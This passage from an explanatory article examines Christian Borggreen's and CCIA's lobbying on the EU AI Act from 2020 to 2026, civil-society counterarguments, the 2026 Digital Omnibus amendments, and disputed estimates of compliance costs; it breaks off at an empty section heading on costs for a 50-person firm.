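# Christian Borggreen on the EU AI Act, innovation costs and European competitiveness

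## Who Christian Borggreen is and the case he made

Christian Borggreen is a public-policy executive who ran the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Between January 2020 and April 2022, Borggreen commented on the plans six times on CCIA's behalf. He supported the idea of regulating AI according to risk, but warned that slow approval procedures would lead European startups to launch their products elsewhere and keep Europe behind in AI.

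Borggreen has spent most of his career in transatlantic digital policy. According to *Christian Borggreen*, a profile page from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, he worked for the United Nations in New York and Santiago, managed digital-economy advocacy at the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU from 2008 to 2010, and then became a policy adviser at the US Mission to the EU. He joined CCIA in August 2014. CCIA's description of his first job there, published at the time, listed digital trade, internet governance and data, but not AI. By February 2020 he was a vice president and head of the Brussels office.

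He still held the post in February 2023, when CCIA (2023) hired a policy manager, Boniface de Champris, to expand its work on AI. The Org's *Christian Borggreen*, an entry on a website of company organisation charts, dates his move to the internet infrastructure company Akamai to July 2023, and there seems to be no firmer date. On 20 September CCIA (2023) announced Daniel Friedlaender as its new head of office without mentioning Borggreen. He has made no known public statement on AI since. In a video interview, the Business Software Alliance's *Tech-à-Tech Featuring Akamai’s Christian Borggreen* (2025), he discussed network infrastructure and cyberattacks. He had therefore left CCIA before EU legislators agreed on the Act's final shape in December 2023, and all his known statements about it predate ChatGPT.

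CCIA has had a Brussels office since 2009. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Policy Group CCIA Speaks Out Against AI Regulation* (2023). The AI Act mattered a great deal to these companies. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Google described itself to the Commission in private meetings as an "AI first company". Borggreen's warnings, however, were about European startups, which are very different from CCIA's best-known members. That difference is a reason to ask what evidence he gave for the warnings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

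### The AI Act in outline

OneTrust and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) describes the Act as a "risk-based regulation". The Act's duties depend on how much harm a particular use of AI could do. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Most of its obligations apply to high-risk systems, which are those that serve as a safety component in certain regulated products or are used in one of several sensitive areas, including hiring and education. Lighter transparency rules ensure that people know, for instance, when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a generated video. Everything else, which includes most AI applications, counts as minimal risk and faces few or no obligations.

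The Commission's original 2021 draft already had this structure. Its opening article, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reprints beside Portugal's comments, contained the bans, the high-risk requirements and the transparency rules.

Nearly all of Borggreen's argument concerns the high-risk tier, where the main burden falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A provider has to manage risks over the system's life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. It also has to give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system must be accurate, robust and secure. Much of this predates the draft law. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published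 by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, lists the requirements the Commission was considering at the White Paper stage: training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, plus special rules for uses such as remote biometric identification.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also show that the system meets the requirements through a conformity assessment, a procedure borrowed from EU product-safety law, which has long covered products like machinery and toys. Depending on the case, either the provider or an outside body carries out the assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, map which procedure applies to each type of system, and they doubt that some of the procedures inherited from product law suit AI at all. A startup that assesses its own product has to do the work but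 controls the timetable, while waiting for an outside body's approval could delay its launch.

### What he said, 2020 to 2022

On 20 January 2020, a month before the Commission was due to publish its first plans, CCIA wrote to three commissioners: Thierry Breton, Margrethe Vestager and Didier Reynders. According to CCIA's summary, Borggreen asked for targeted intervention instead of a "one-size-fits-all" law, with rules concentrated on the most sensitive applications and sectors, such as public health. Petitjean wrote more bluntly in *Industry giants make their voices heard*, a report for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, that CCIA opposed "horizontal" regulation, meaning one law for AI across all sectors. At about the same time, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was asking Commission vice-presidents for "proportionate" rules, a word Borggreen also used in June.

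The EU chose a horizontal law, so Borggreen lost that point, and he doesn't seem to have pressed it again. The letter's other argument, that duties should depend on risk, was close to what the Commission wanted anyway.

The Commission published its White Paper, a consultation document, on 19 February 2020. One option it set out was mandatory testing of high-risk applications before they could enter the EU market. CCIA (2020) mentioned that option in its statement the same day, but Borggreen did not object to it. He welcomed the Commission's "laudable ambitions" and its promise to assess its ideas carefully and consult. The statement contained nothing yet about cost or delay.

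Borggreen gave the warning on 12 June 2020, in response to the consultation. The Commission had said that a prior conformity assessment could include procedures for testing, inspection or certification. Borggreen asked for a "more nuanced and proportionate" definition of high-risk applications. In the passage that best represents his position, he said that a "lengthy, bureaucratic approval process" could "encourage European startups to launch elsewhere" and so "keep Europe behind in the global AI race". CCIA (2020) published the remark with a summary of its comments, and neither includes a figure or source for the claim.

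The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a fuller case in a response filed the same day. It also feared that conformity assessment would weaken Europe's position. Borggreen spoke of a race without naming Europe's competitors, but ITIF's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020) ranks the United States first and China second, with the EU behind them, and cites a report by the Center for Data Innovation for the ranking.

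In September CCIA responded to a second consultation, on the Commission's roadmap for a law. This time the release does not quote Borggreen. CCIA (2020) accepted a combination of *ex ante* enforcement (checks before a product reaches the market) and *ex post* enforcement (action by authorities afterwards). It then repeated the June warning almost word for word, but where the June version said a slow system could "encourage" startups to launch elsewhere, this one said it could "force" them to, without explaining the change.

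Borggreen's letter to the Commission of 31 March 2021, three weeks before the proposal, also went further. In CCIA's summary, he cautioned against "imposing conformity assessment requirements" because they "would delay" the arrival of new AI products in the EU and give European innovators a reason to launch abroad. In June 2020 he had objected to a long and bureaucratic approval process rather than to conformity assessment as such, and had said "could" instead of "would". The change may not mean much, since the summary's wording may be the press office's and not his. Read literally, though, the 2021 claim is much broader, because it would cover even a quick check that a company runs on its own product.

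The Commission presented the AI Act on 21 April 2021, with comprehensive requirements for high-risk systems before sale and fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue. Borggreen's response was mild. He was "encouraged" by the risk-based approach, hoped for clarifications that would avoid "unnecessary red tape for developers and users", and said that AI would be key to Europe's economic recovery and competitiveness. In CCIA's release, he closed with "regulation alone will not make the EU a leader in AI". Hardly anyone in the Commission would have disagreed with this claim, which is weaker than the June 2020 argument it resembles. Regulation that is not enough to make Europe a leader could still be harmless, or even help somewhat.

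Borggreen made his last statement on the Act on 22 April 2022, after two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, had presented their joint draft report on it. He urged lawmakers to narrow the definition of AI and to avoid "over-regulating entire categories of technologies", so as not to hamper innovation. He no longer mentioned the race or the startups that might launch elsewhere. In the same release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), CCIA asked for a clear method of deciding what is high-risk, advised against blanket bans, and welcomed amendments that it thought improved legal clarity.

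### The industry papers around him

Two documents from these years hold more of the detailed case than Borggreen's own remarks, although neither carries his name.

On 4 October 2021 CCIA and nine other associations signed a letter on the proposal. The signatories included groups for delivery and ride-hailing platforms as well as the general technology lobby. ZPP, a Polish employers' union and one of the signatories, published the text as *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act* (2021). The letter objects to particular provisions and gives reasons.

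The letter's first complaint is about the definition of AI, which was broad enough to include "statistical methods" and therefore tools that most software companies use. Its next complaint is about who should carry the duties. A company may offer a general-purpose model or programming interface with no high-risk use in mind, and a customer may then use it for a high-risk purpose. In the letter's example, a police force adopts an open tool for detecting deepfakes, and the original company would then owe duties it has neither the knowledge nor the means to fulfil. The associations made a similar point about monitoring after sale, since a supplier often cannot see how customers have built its service into their own systems.

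The associations also objected to handing over source code to market authorities and to a requirement that training data be "complete" and "free of any errors", which they called an impossible standard. They questioned why software that allocates tasks to workers should be high-risk, and argued that the Commission should weigh the benefits of restricting it against reduced access to flexible work. That argument seems to reflect the interests of delivery and ride-hailing platforms.

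Some of these objections were good, and legislators acted on them. The final Act requires data to be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible", and its definition of AI no longer relies on a list of techniques that includes statistical approaches. The second change is roughly what Borggreen asked for in April 2022. But the letter contains no cost figure, cites no study, and does not mention the United States or China or claim that startups will leave. Its reasons all come from the text of the proposal. They support the claim that parts of the draft were unworkable, but offer little evidence about how Europe would fare if those parts stayed in.

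CCIA's position paper of January 2022 continued in the same direction. CCIA presented it as a set of recommendations on scope and compliance, and quoted Inma Perez Ruiz, a policy adviser in its Brussels office. She wanted a proper risk assessment to determine when a particular use poses a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Her statement, too, was friendly to the project as a whole and included no figures.

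### The argument, step by step

Borggreen never set out his case in one place, but the six statements together form this argument: a broad law with checks before sale makes AI products slower and more expensive to bring to market, so startups launch outside Europe, and Europe, already behind, stays behind or falls further behind.

Borggreen's objection to the breadth of the AI definition is the best supported part of his case. Under the 2021 draft, a system was high-risk if it met the definition of AI and had a listed use, so a wider definition brought more systems into the high-risk tier under each of those uses. For example, a simple statistical formula that a recruitment agency uses to rank applicants would be a high-risk AI system under a wide definition, with the full set of duties, but ordinary software under a narrow one. This is why the definition mattered so much to the industry.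 Borggreen himself only asked for it to be narrowed. The reasons are in the joint letter, and they are specific enough to compare with the draft.

A check before sale causes some delay, almost by definition. The important question is how much it would add to the testing a careful company would do anyway, and Borggreen gave no estimate of this. His argument in June 2020 rested entirely on the words "lengthy" and "bureaucratic". The Commission had mentioned testing, inspection or certification but had not yet proposed a procedure whose length anyone could estimate. It was fair to warn about a design still to come, but as a prediction his argument assumed, without showing, that the procedure would be slow. He also gave no estimate of the financial cost, though estimates of compliance costs were soon disputed.

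He gave no example, survey or comparison with an earlier law to support the next step, that startups would launch elsewhere. "Launch elsewhere" could mean that a company in Berlin releases its product first in the United States and brings it to Europe later, or that the founders move the company abroad. The first is easy to believe where European checks are slow. Moving abroad would help them less than it seems, because the 2021 proposal, in the text reproduced by the Council of the EU, covered any provider placing a system on the EU market, wherever the provider was based. A startup that moved to California could escape the Act only by giving up European customers, at least for a time. Borggreen's phrase fits the first meaning better. In that case, Europe would get some products later, which is a real loss but a smaller one than losing the companies.

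The last step, from startups launching elsewhere to a continent that stays behind, is also an assertion. He did not say behind whom, or by what measure. China appears in none of the six statements as CCIA published them. The United States appears once, in the summary of the March 2021 letter, as a "like-minded" partner with whom the EU should build alliances. The step also holds only if regulation explains much of Europe's position, compared with money, computing power or the size of its technology companies. His remark that regulation alone would not make the EU a leader suggests that he thought other things mattered too, but he did not say what they were.

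CCIA's announcements of the two letters, the June 2020 comments and the position paper contain no cost figure, length of delay, named startup or study. The announcements are summaries, and the documents themselves may have gone further.

### What he wanted instead

His remedies were more definite than his forecasts. He most consistently argued for a small high-risk class. In June 2020 he asked for a better-fitting definition of it. In September 2020 CCIA said regulators should target specific risky uses rather than whole categories of technology, so facial recognition, for example, would not automatically be high-risk in every use. The March 2021 letter proposed limiting new legal requirements to a "narrowly defined" set of applications.

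For the systems that remained in the class, CCIA proposed in its June 2020 comments that companies test their own products against the EU's requirements before launch and take responsibility for the result. Authorities would step in afterwards, "when required and in limited circumstances". This comes from the association's summary, not Borggreen's quoted words, but he was its spokesman that day and his remarks are consistent with it. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that big technology companies lobbied for self-assessment of high-risk systems while the Commission was writing the law.

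The proposal is hard to reconcile with the March 2021 letter. A company that tests its product against legal requirements before selling it is carrying out one of the two forms of conformity assessment that the Act recognises. Borggreen can't have opposed that form if he stood by what CCIA had said nine months earlier. Most likely, he objected to having to submit a file and wait for someone else's approval, and the March summary stated that objection too broadly.

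On that reading, Borggreen's disagreement with the Commission was fairly narrow. Both wanted rules based on risk, and both accepted that a company should meet them before launch. They disagreed about how many systems the rules should cover and who should do the checking. Self-testing is quicker, and the company usually knows its system better than an inspector does. But the company has a financial interest in the result, and an authority that acts only after launch will find some faults only once the system has turned down job applicants or misjudged a patient. Borggreen does not address this objection in his published statements.

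## CCIA Europe's later demands and the answer from civil-society groups

By the time the European Parliament voted on the AI Act in 2023, ChatGPT had widened the debate. Borggreen had talked mostly about AI systems with a particular use, but Parliament now also wanted duties for foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, regardless of their use. Boniface de Champris, whom CCIA had hired in February 2023, became the main spokesman on the Act for its Brussels office, CCIA Europe.

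Two parliamentary committees adopted their position on the Act in May. In a press release that day, *AI Act*, CCIA Europe welcomed a definition of AI in line with the OECD's and a higher threshold for calling a system high-risk. Borggreen had asked for changes of both kinds. But CCIA accused MEPs of "abandoning the risk-based structure of the Act" by lengthening the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It said this would put European developers at a disadvantage against foreign ones, but did not explain why. The Act also binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a European startup is affected more only to the extent that more of its customers are there.

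After the full Parliament voted on 14 June, de Champris said in CCIA Europe's release *AI Act* (2023) that the EU was about to lead in regulating AI, but "whether it will lead on AI innovation still remains to be seen". Borggreen had made much the same point in 2021. In the 2023 release, the association also warned against targeting systems "only because they attract a lot of media attention", presumably meaning chatbots.

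CCIA's charge that Parliament abandoned the risk-based approach fits foundation models, where Parliament had attached duties to a kind of technology rather than to risky uses. The charge is exaggerated elsewhere, because the risk-based approach consists of listing risky uses, and CCIA's real complaint was that Parliament had listed harmless ones.

### Twelve recommendations, July 2023

The next month, CCIA Europe set out its full case in *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a paper for the final negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The paper made twelve recommendations and discussed the draft article by article, which Borggreen's short statements never did.

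Parliament wanted the developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to involve independent experts. CCIA objected that this went well beyond the duties for high-risk systems. It wanted duties to apply only when someone put a model to a high-risk use, and it opposed conformity assessment for general-purpose systems as such. A developer that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions would be exempt. This safeguard looks weak by itself, since instructions don't prevent high-risk use. CCIA's answer was that a customer who substantially modifies a model and makes it high-risk becomes the new provider, with a provider's duties.

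CCIA applied the same thinking to the division of duties in general. It wanted them to fall on whoever can best tell whether a use is high-risk, "namely, the deployer". Under this approach, for example, rules on transparency and content safety would bind whoever runs ChatGPT, not the developer of the underlying GPT-3 model (OpenAI is both). As the ten associations had rightly pointed out in 2021, the original developer often can't know what customers will do. But a deployer can't inspect the training data or repair a fault in the model. CCIA accepted that developers owe deployers documentation and help, and left the parties to settle the details, by contract if necessary. A startup negotiating such a contract with Google or Microsoft would have little bargaining power.

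Parliament wanted developers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. CCIA called this unworkable. It argued that because many models train on the open web, the duty "would amount to disclosing all the content on the internet", and that it might expose trade secrets. CCIA added that EU copyright law already lets rights holders refuse the use of their works. The objection is strong against a list of every work but much weaker against the summary Parliament had asked for. Legislators kept a summary duty in the final Act.

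They dropped another of Parliament's additions, which would have made the recommender systems of very large social platforms high-risk. These systems choose which posts a user sees. CCIA argued that they merely personalise a service, and that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already obliges such platforms to assess the systemic risks. The two laws did overlap, but the provision covered only platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, so CCIA was speaking here for members like Meta and Google, not for startups.

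CCIA Europe raised Borggreen's concern about slow approvals again in a recommendation on notification. Under Parliament's text, a company would have had to notify an authority if it thought its system was not high-risk despite having a listed use. CCIA objected that EU product law requires prior authorisation only for exceptional products such as medicines, and that notifications might overload the authorities and cause "deadlocks". This objection is more persuasive than Borggreen's 2020 warning because CCIA explained where the delay would come from. Legislators settled on a lighter rule, under which the company decides for itself and records the exemption in an EU database.

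### From narrower rules to later ones

On 26 June 2025, with the Act already law and EU leaders meeting in Brussels, CCIA Europe called for a "stop-the-clock", a pause in implementation until the missing standards and guidance were ready. "Europe cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake," said Daniel Friedlaender, its head of office, in CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025). The duties for general-purpose models were due to start five weeks later, and essential guidance on them was still missing.

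The complaint about standards had merit. A harmonised standard turns a legal phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into steps a company can follow, and authorities presume that a company following it complies. Without one, the company has to guess what the phrase requires. Without a standard, a provider of biometric systems can also lose the option of assessing its own system and have to wait for an outside body to do it, which is the kind of delay Borggreen seems to have feared.

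On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The high-risk duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available. They would start no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" action, including a higher computing-power threshold for treating a model as a "systemic risk".

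CCIA Europe's detailed response, *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), contains eight requests. CCIA accepted the two final dates but wanted them fixed, because a Commission decision could otherwise leave companies with only six months' notice. It asked for a twelve-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content, for new systems as well as old ones. It also asked that companies be free to choose another assessor where the Commission proposed to carry out conformity assessments itself, again to avoid "deadlocks". It wanted national authorities to recognise one another's decisions, regulators to have a formal duty to promote innovation, and the AI rules to overlap less with data-protection and cybersecurity law. It supported the Commission's plans to relax the duty to train staff in AI and to let companies use sensitive personal data to detect bias in any AI system.

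The Act gives small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) some relief, such as simpler technical documentation, and the Commission proposed extending it to somewhat larger companies. CCIA's last request was to extend it to companies of every size, arguing that "using company size as a proxy for risk is deeply flawed and discriminatory". This is consistent with basing rules on risk, and CCIA had said the same about large platforms in 2023. But it conflicts with Borggreen's concern for startups, because they already had the relief and extending it to Google would help only their larger competitors.

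Borggreen's successors kept much of his case. They supported risk-based rules, wanted a small high-risk class and were suspicious of queues for approval. They added arguments about foundation models, copyright, standards and deadlines. His prediction that startups would launch elsewhere appears in none of these five documents. CCIA instead spoke of slower innovation and, in 2025, cited the €3.4 trillion that it said the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030. The later case is easier to check than Borggreen's because it relies partly on whether standards exist, which anyone can find out.

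### The case for stricter rules

Civil-society groups objected from the beginning that the Act protected people too little. When the Commission presented its draft in April 2021, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, said that it failed to ban all forms of biometric mass surveillance and left "a worrying gap for discriminatory and surveillance technologies used by governments and companies". *EU Announces Tough Draft Rules on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a Reuters report published by Insurance Journal, includes her criticism just after Borggreen's hope for less red tape.

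CCIA replied in the 2023 recommendations. Parliament had by then proposed a full ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, and CCIA warned that the wording would also cover voice assistants. It suggested exempting systems that a user knowingly interacts with, which would have solved that problem. But it also suggested limiting the ban to public authorities, which would not have closed the gap Chander had identified where companies were concerned.

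Another objection is that industry counts the cost of regulation but ignores the harm AI can cause. In *The Digital Omnibus*, an article for the campaign group Liberties, Simon says that large technology companies call the safeguards "too expensive" while delay leaves people "exposed to errors, bias, and discrimination for far longer". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory gives examples in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Biased algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people. The Netherlands had tens of thousands of victims, most of them from low-income households or with a migrant background, and some ended up in debt or homeless.

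None of these harms would appear in a company's compliance budget, and a check that prevented one such case could justify a lot of paperwork elsewhere. The examples are weaker evidence that the Act's checks would work. All of them involve governments using algorithms on their own citizens, and neither Vranken nor Simon shows that a conformity assessment would have found the fault. CCIA counters that badly drafted rules also do harm. In 2023 it pointed out that Parliament's ban on emotion recognition at work could outlaw an alarm that wakes a drowsy driver. That was a good example, and the final ban makes an exception for safety.

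The groups also say that narrowing the high-risk class removes protection from the people AI systems judge. Their main concern is the rule that lets a company exempt itself. For example, a firm selling software for recruiters may conclude that its product poses no significant risk, and most of the Act's duties then no longer apply to it. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and more than 100 other groups called this a loophole in 2023. As a compromise, exempted systems had to be entered in a public database, a requirement the Omnibus proposal would have abolished. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now called the result "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act", in a comment reproduced in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026).

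Dot Europe, another technology association, argued that a company with a reasoned exemption should not have to appear in a database of high-risk systems, and CCIA later regretted that this requirement had survived. The consumer group BEUC answers in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that companies must write down their reasons anyway and give them to authorities on request, so registering costs almost nothing. BEUC's argument is stronger, because an authority can ask for a file only if it knows that the system exists.

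### Whose interests the startups serve

Corporate Europe Observatory mainly criticises the companies' motives. Through freedom-of-information requests, it obtained documents from 2022 in which Google complained to the Commission that a French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to providers of general-purpose AI. Microsoft saw no need for a section on such systems at all. Vranken calls the risk-based approach "a Big Tech talking point to avoid regulating the development of foundation models". He says startups gave the large companies "unexpected support" when France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha pressed their governments to resist rules for such models in the name of innovation. In a later investigation, summarised in Corpwatchers' *Trojan horses*, Corporate Europe Observatory and two partner groups accuse the two startups of having "captured the policy-making process" together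 with Big Tech.

Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports that the digital industry's lobbying budget rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, based on a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl using the EU's transparency register. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech Spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. Vranken adds that 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, up to November, were with industry. The budgets cover all EU digital policy, not just the AI Act, and they don't show that CCIA's arguments are wrong. Some of CCIA's requests do fit the criticism, however. Moving duties from model developers to deployers would shift them from CCIA's largest members to those members' customers, including many European startups.

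This criticism is weaker because smaller companies also asked for delay, for their own reasons. In its autumn 2025 open letter *Help Europe Lead in AI*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk duties until six months after standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) were ready, and until August 2027 at the earliest. Only 15 of 45 planned standards had appeared, and only eight of the 27 member states had named the authorities that would supervise the market. Toffaletti, who runs the association, argues in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that small firms, unlike large model developers, cannot absorb such uncertainty. He is no ally of CCIA's members, since he also urges Europe to resist "pressure from powerful incumbents". The European AI Forum likewise described the delay as a long-standing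 demand of European startups.

BEUC answers that the companies calling for a pause were mainly responsible for holding up the standards. If so, they would be benefiting from a problem they had largely caused. BEUC's evidence is an open letter of July 2025 against the delay, which is weak support for such a serious accusation. Even if the accusation is true, it has little bearing on small firms, which would have faced the same missing standards whoever was at fault.

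Other groups criticized the procedure. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which Access Now, EDRi and dozens of others signed in April 2026, called on legislators to reject the Omnibus outright, partly because the Commission had produced no impact assessment. CCIA stressed the August 2026 deadline and suggested passing the new dates separately if the rest took too long, but it did not defend the lack of an assessment. Separating the dates would have met part of the objection, but the Commission did not split its proposal.

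### What the Omnibus changed

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It came into force on 27 July. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators acknowledge that delays in standards and national preparations had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

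| Issue | What CCIA Europe wanted | What civil-society groups wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | No delay; failing that, BEUC wanted a short, unconditional and non-renewable one | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Twelve months' grace for all systems | No delay | Grace until 2 December 2026, only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
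| Registration of self-exempted systems | Abolish it | Keep it in full | Kept, with less information |
| Relief for smaller companies | Extend it to all companies | Keep it for SMEs | Extended to companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Allow it for all AI systems | Reject it or limit it to exceptional cases | Allowed for all AI systems where strictly necessary |

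CCIA got exactly the high-risk dates it had asked for, with a delay of sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve for AI in regulated products. The Commission's movable start date was dropped, which also suited BEUC's fallback position, since BEUC had disliked the uncertainty as much as CCIA had. The small firms got their minimum of August 2027, but whether they get six months with finished standards depends on when the standards are ready.

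CCIA was nonetheless disappointed. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called the delay "the bare minimum", and de Champris complained of "so much effort and political grandstanding" for so little. He had some reason to complain, since the labelling rules took effect in August with a very short grace period and CCIA never got the wider pause it wanted. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Omnibus did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, which had been CCIA's most urgent concern in June 2025.

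The Omnibus somewhat narrowed the high-risk class, which Borggreen had wanted to be narrower in the original law. AI that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act, although the Commission can add AI requirements under machinery law. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* criticises the machinery change because machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory may also monitor workers or set their pace.

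Civil-society groups kept the database but lost two useful entries from it: the countries where a system is in use and the reason for its exemption. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), concedes that "many of the worst suggested changes did not prevail". Its greatest concern is the delay, because systems with a listed use that are already on the market before 2 December 2027 escape the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. A company could release a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 and, if its design changed little, sell it indefinitely without meeting the requirements. Frequent updates will probably bring many such products under the law eventually, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

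## What compliance costs, and what it costs small firms

Borggreen never said what the AI Act would cost a company. The Commission published two documents in April 2021 with very different estimates, and most of the figures in the later debate come from the higher one.

The Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). It estimates the yearly cost of complying with the planned rules for a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The researchers estimated how long each task would take, multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour, and added purchases such as security testing. The costs were €2,763 for data quality, €4,390 for documentation and records, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight, and €10,733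 for robustness and accuracy. The total is €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's development cost, for a company that does none of this already. Allowing for normal good practice, the researchers expected about €18,600 by 2025.

A quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, costs much more. For a company of 100 people without one, Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up and taking one product through conformity assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,000. Upkeep would then cost €71,400 a year, mostly for the salary of one compliance employee. For a company of 50 people, the scaled-down estimate for the first year is €216,000 to €319,000, including upkeep.

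These numbers come mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips who knew the EU's rules for medical devices. One person is a thin basis for them, although six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the study's workshop thought his figures the most realistic. They may be too high for less strictly regulated products, but there are also reasons to think them too low. Most of the experts at a workshop on the estimates said €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. The study also left out legal advice, which cost €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the cost of waiting for certification before a launch, which Borggreen had warned about.

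The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) puts the cost at only €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if an outside body has to review it. The Commission started from the same study. It removed the cost of robustness and accuracy, because a competent company tests whether its product works anyway, and the cost of human oversight, because the deployer pays for that. It then cut the remaining €10,000 or so by about a third to account for other work that companies would do regardless. It also assumed that companies facing an outside review already had a quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that including the cost of one would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one.

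Most of these adjustments are reasonable, but the last is hard to defend. The Commission argued that companies whose products already undergo outside checks have quality systems. It inferred that suppliers of biometric identification have them too, because no customer would risk its reputation on a system without proper quality control. Neither argument covers a startup selling hiring software, which the Act requires to have a quality system even though it assesses its own product. The Commission concluded that the rules "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs". Its contractors had written that the upfront cost "could effectively impose an entry barrier", though they expected only a moderate effect on the survival of SMEs.

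The two documents' estimates of how much AI the rules would cover are closer. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of applications to be high-risk, and Renda and colleagues assumed 10 percent, while admitting that nobody knew the real share. On that basis, the Commission put the total compliance cost for the EU at €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

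### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation published a far higher estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent.

The €31 billion figure seems to come from a table in the supporting study, whose entries for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. The table shows what compliance would cost if the rules applied to every AI system in the EU, the market grew quickly, and no company already met any of the requirements.

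*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), by the team behind the study, called the Center's figures "grossly exaggerated". It pointed out that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems and that companies already do some of the work. With both corrections, the study's high-growth figures for the same five years add up to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessment. Mueller's total is about thirteen times the comparable figure of €2.4 billion.

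Mueller defended it to Tech Monitor by saying sectors with high-risk uses made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy, and that the Commission's 10 percent was arbitrary. He was right that the 10 percent was a guess. But the Act regulates particular uses rather than whole sectors. At a university, for example, it treats software that decides admissions as high-risk, but not software that plans the timetable. Even if 35 percent of all AI were high-risk, his method would give about €11 billion.

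He had a better answer on existing good practice, asking why the law was necessary if companies already did this work. The Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both had a point, because companies have more reason to meet some requirements than others. A firm selling recruitment software wants it to be accurate, since its customers would notice if it weren't. It has less reason to check whether the software is unfair to applicants, who aren't its customers. The Commission's discount for existing practice is therefore more convincing for accuracy than for bias testing.

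Critics also questioned the Center's independence. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) lists staff of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook among ITIF's board members. This doesn't show who paid for the report, and the report's main error is in its arithmetic, regardless of who paid.

The €31 billion figure was still being cited in March 2026, when The Parliament Magazine published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology association DIGITALEUROPE. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) also repeats the figure of a 20 percent fall in investment, but gives DIGITALEUROPE's own cost estimate as €3.3 billion a year, or about half the headline figure over five years. By then Mueller's five-year period had ended, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

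### What a firm of 50 people would pay

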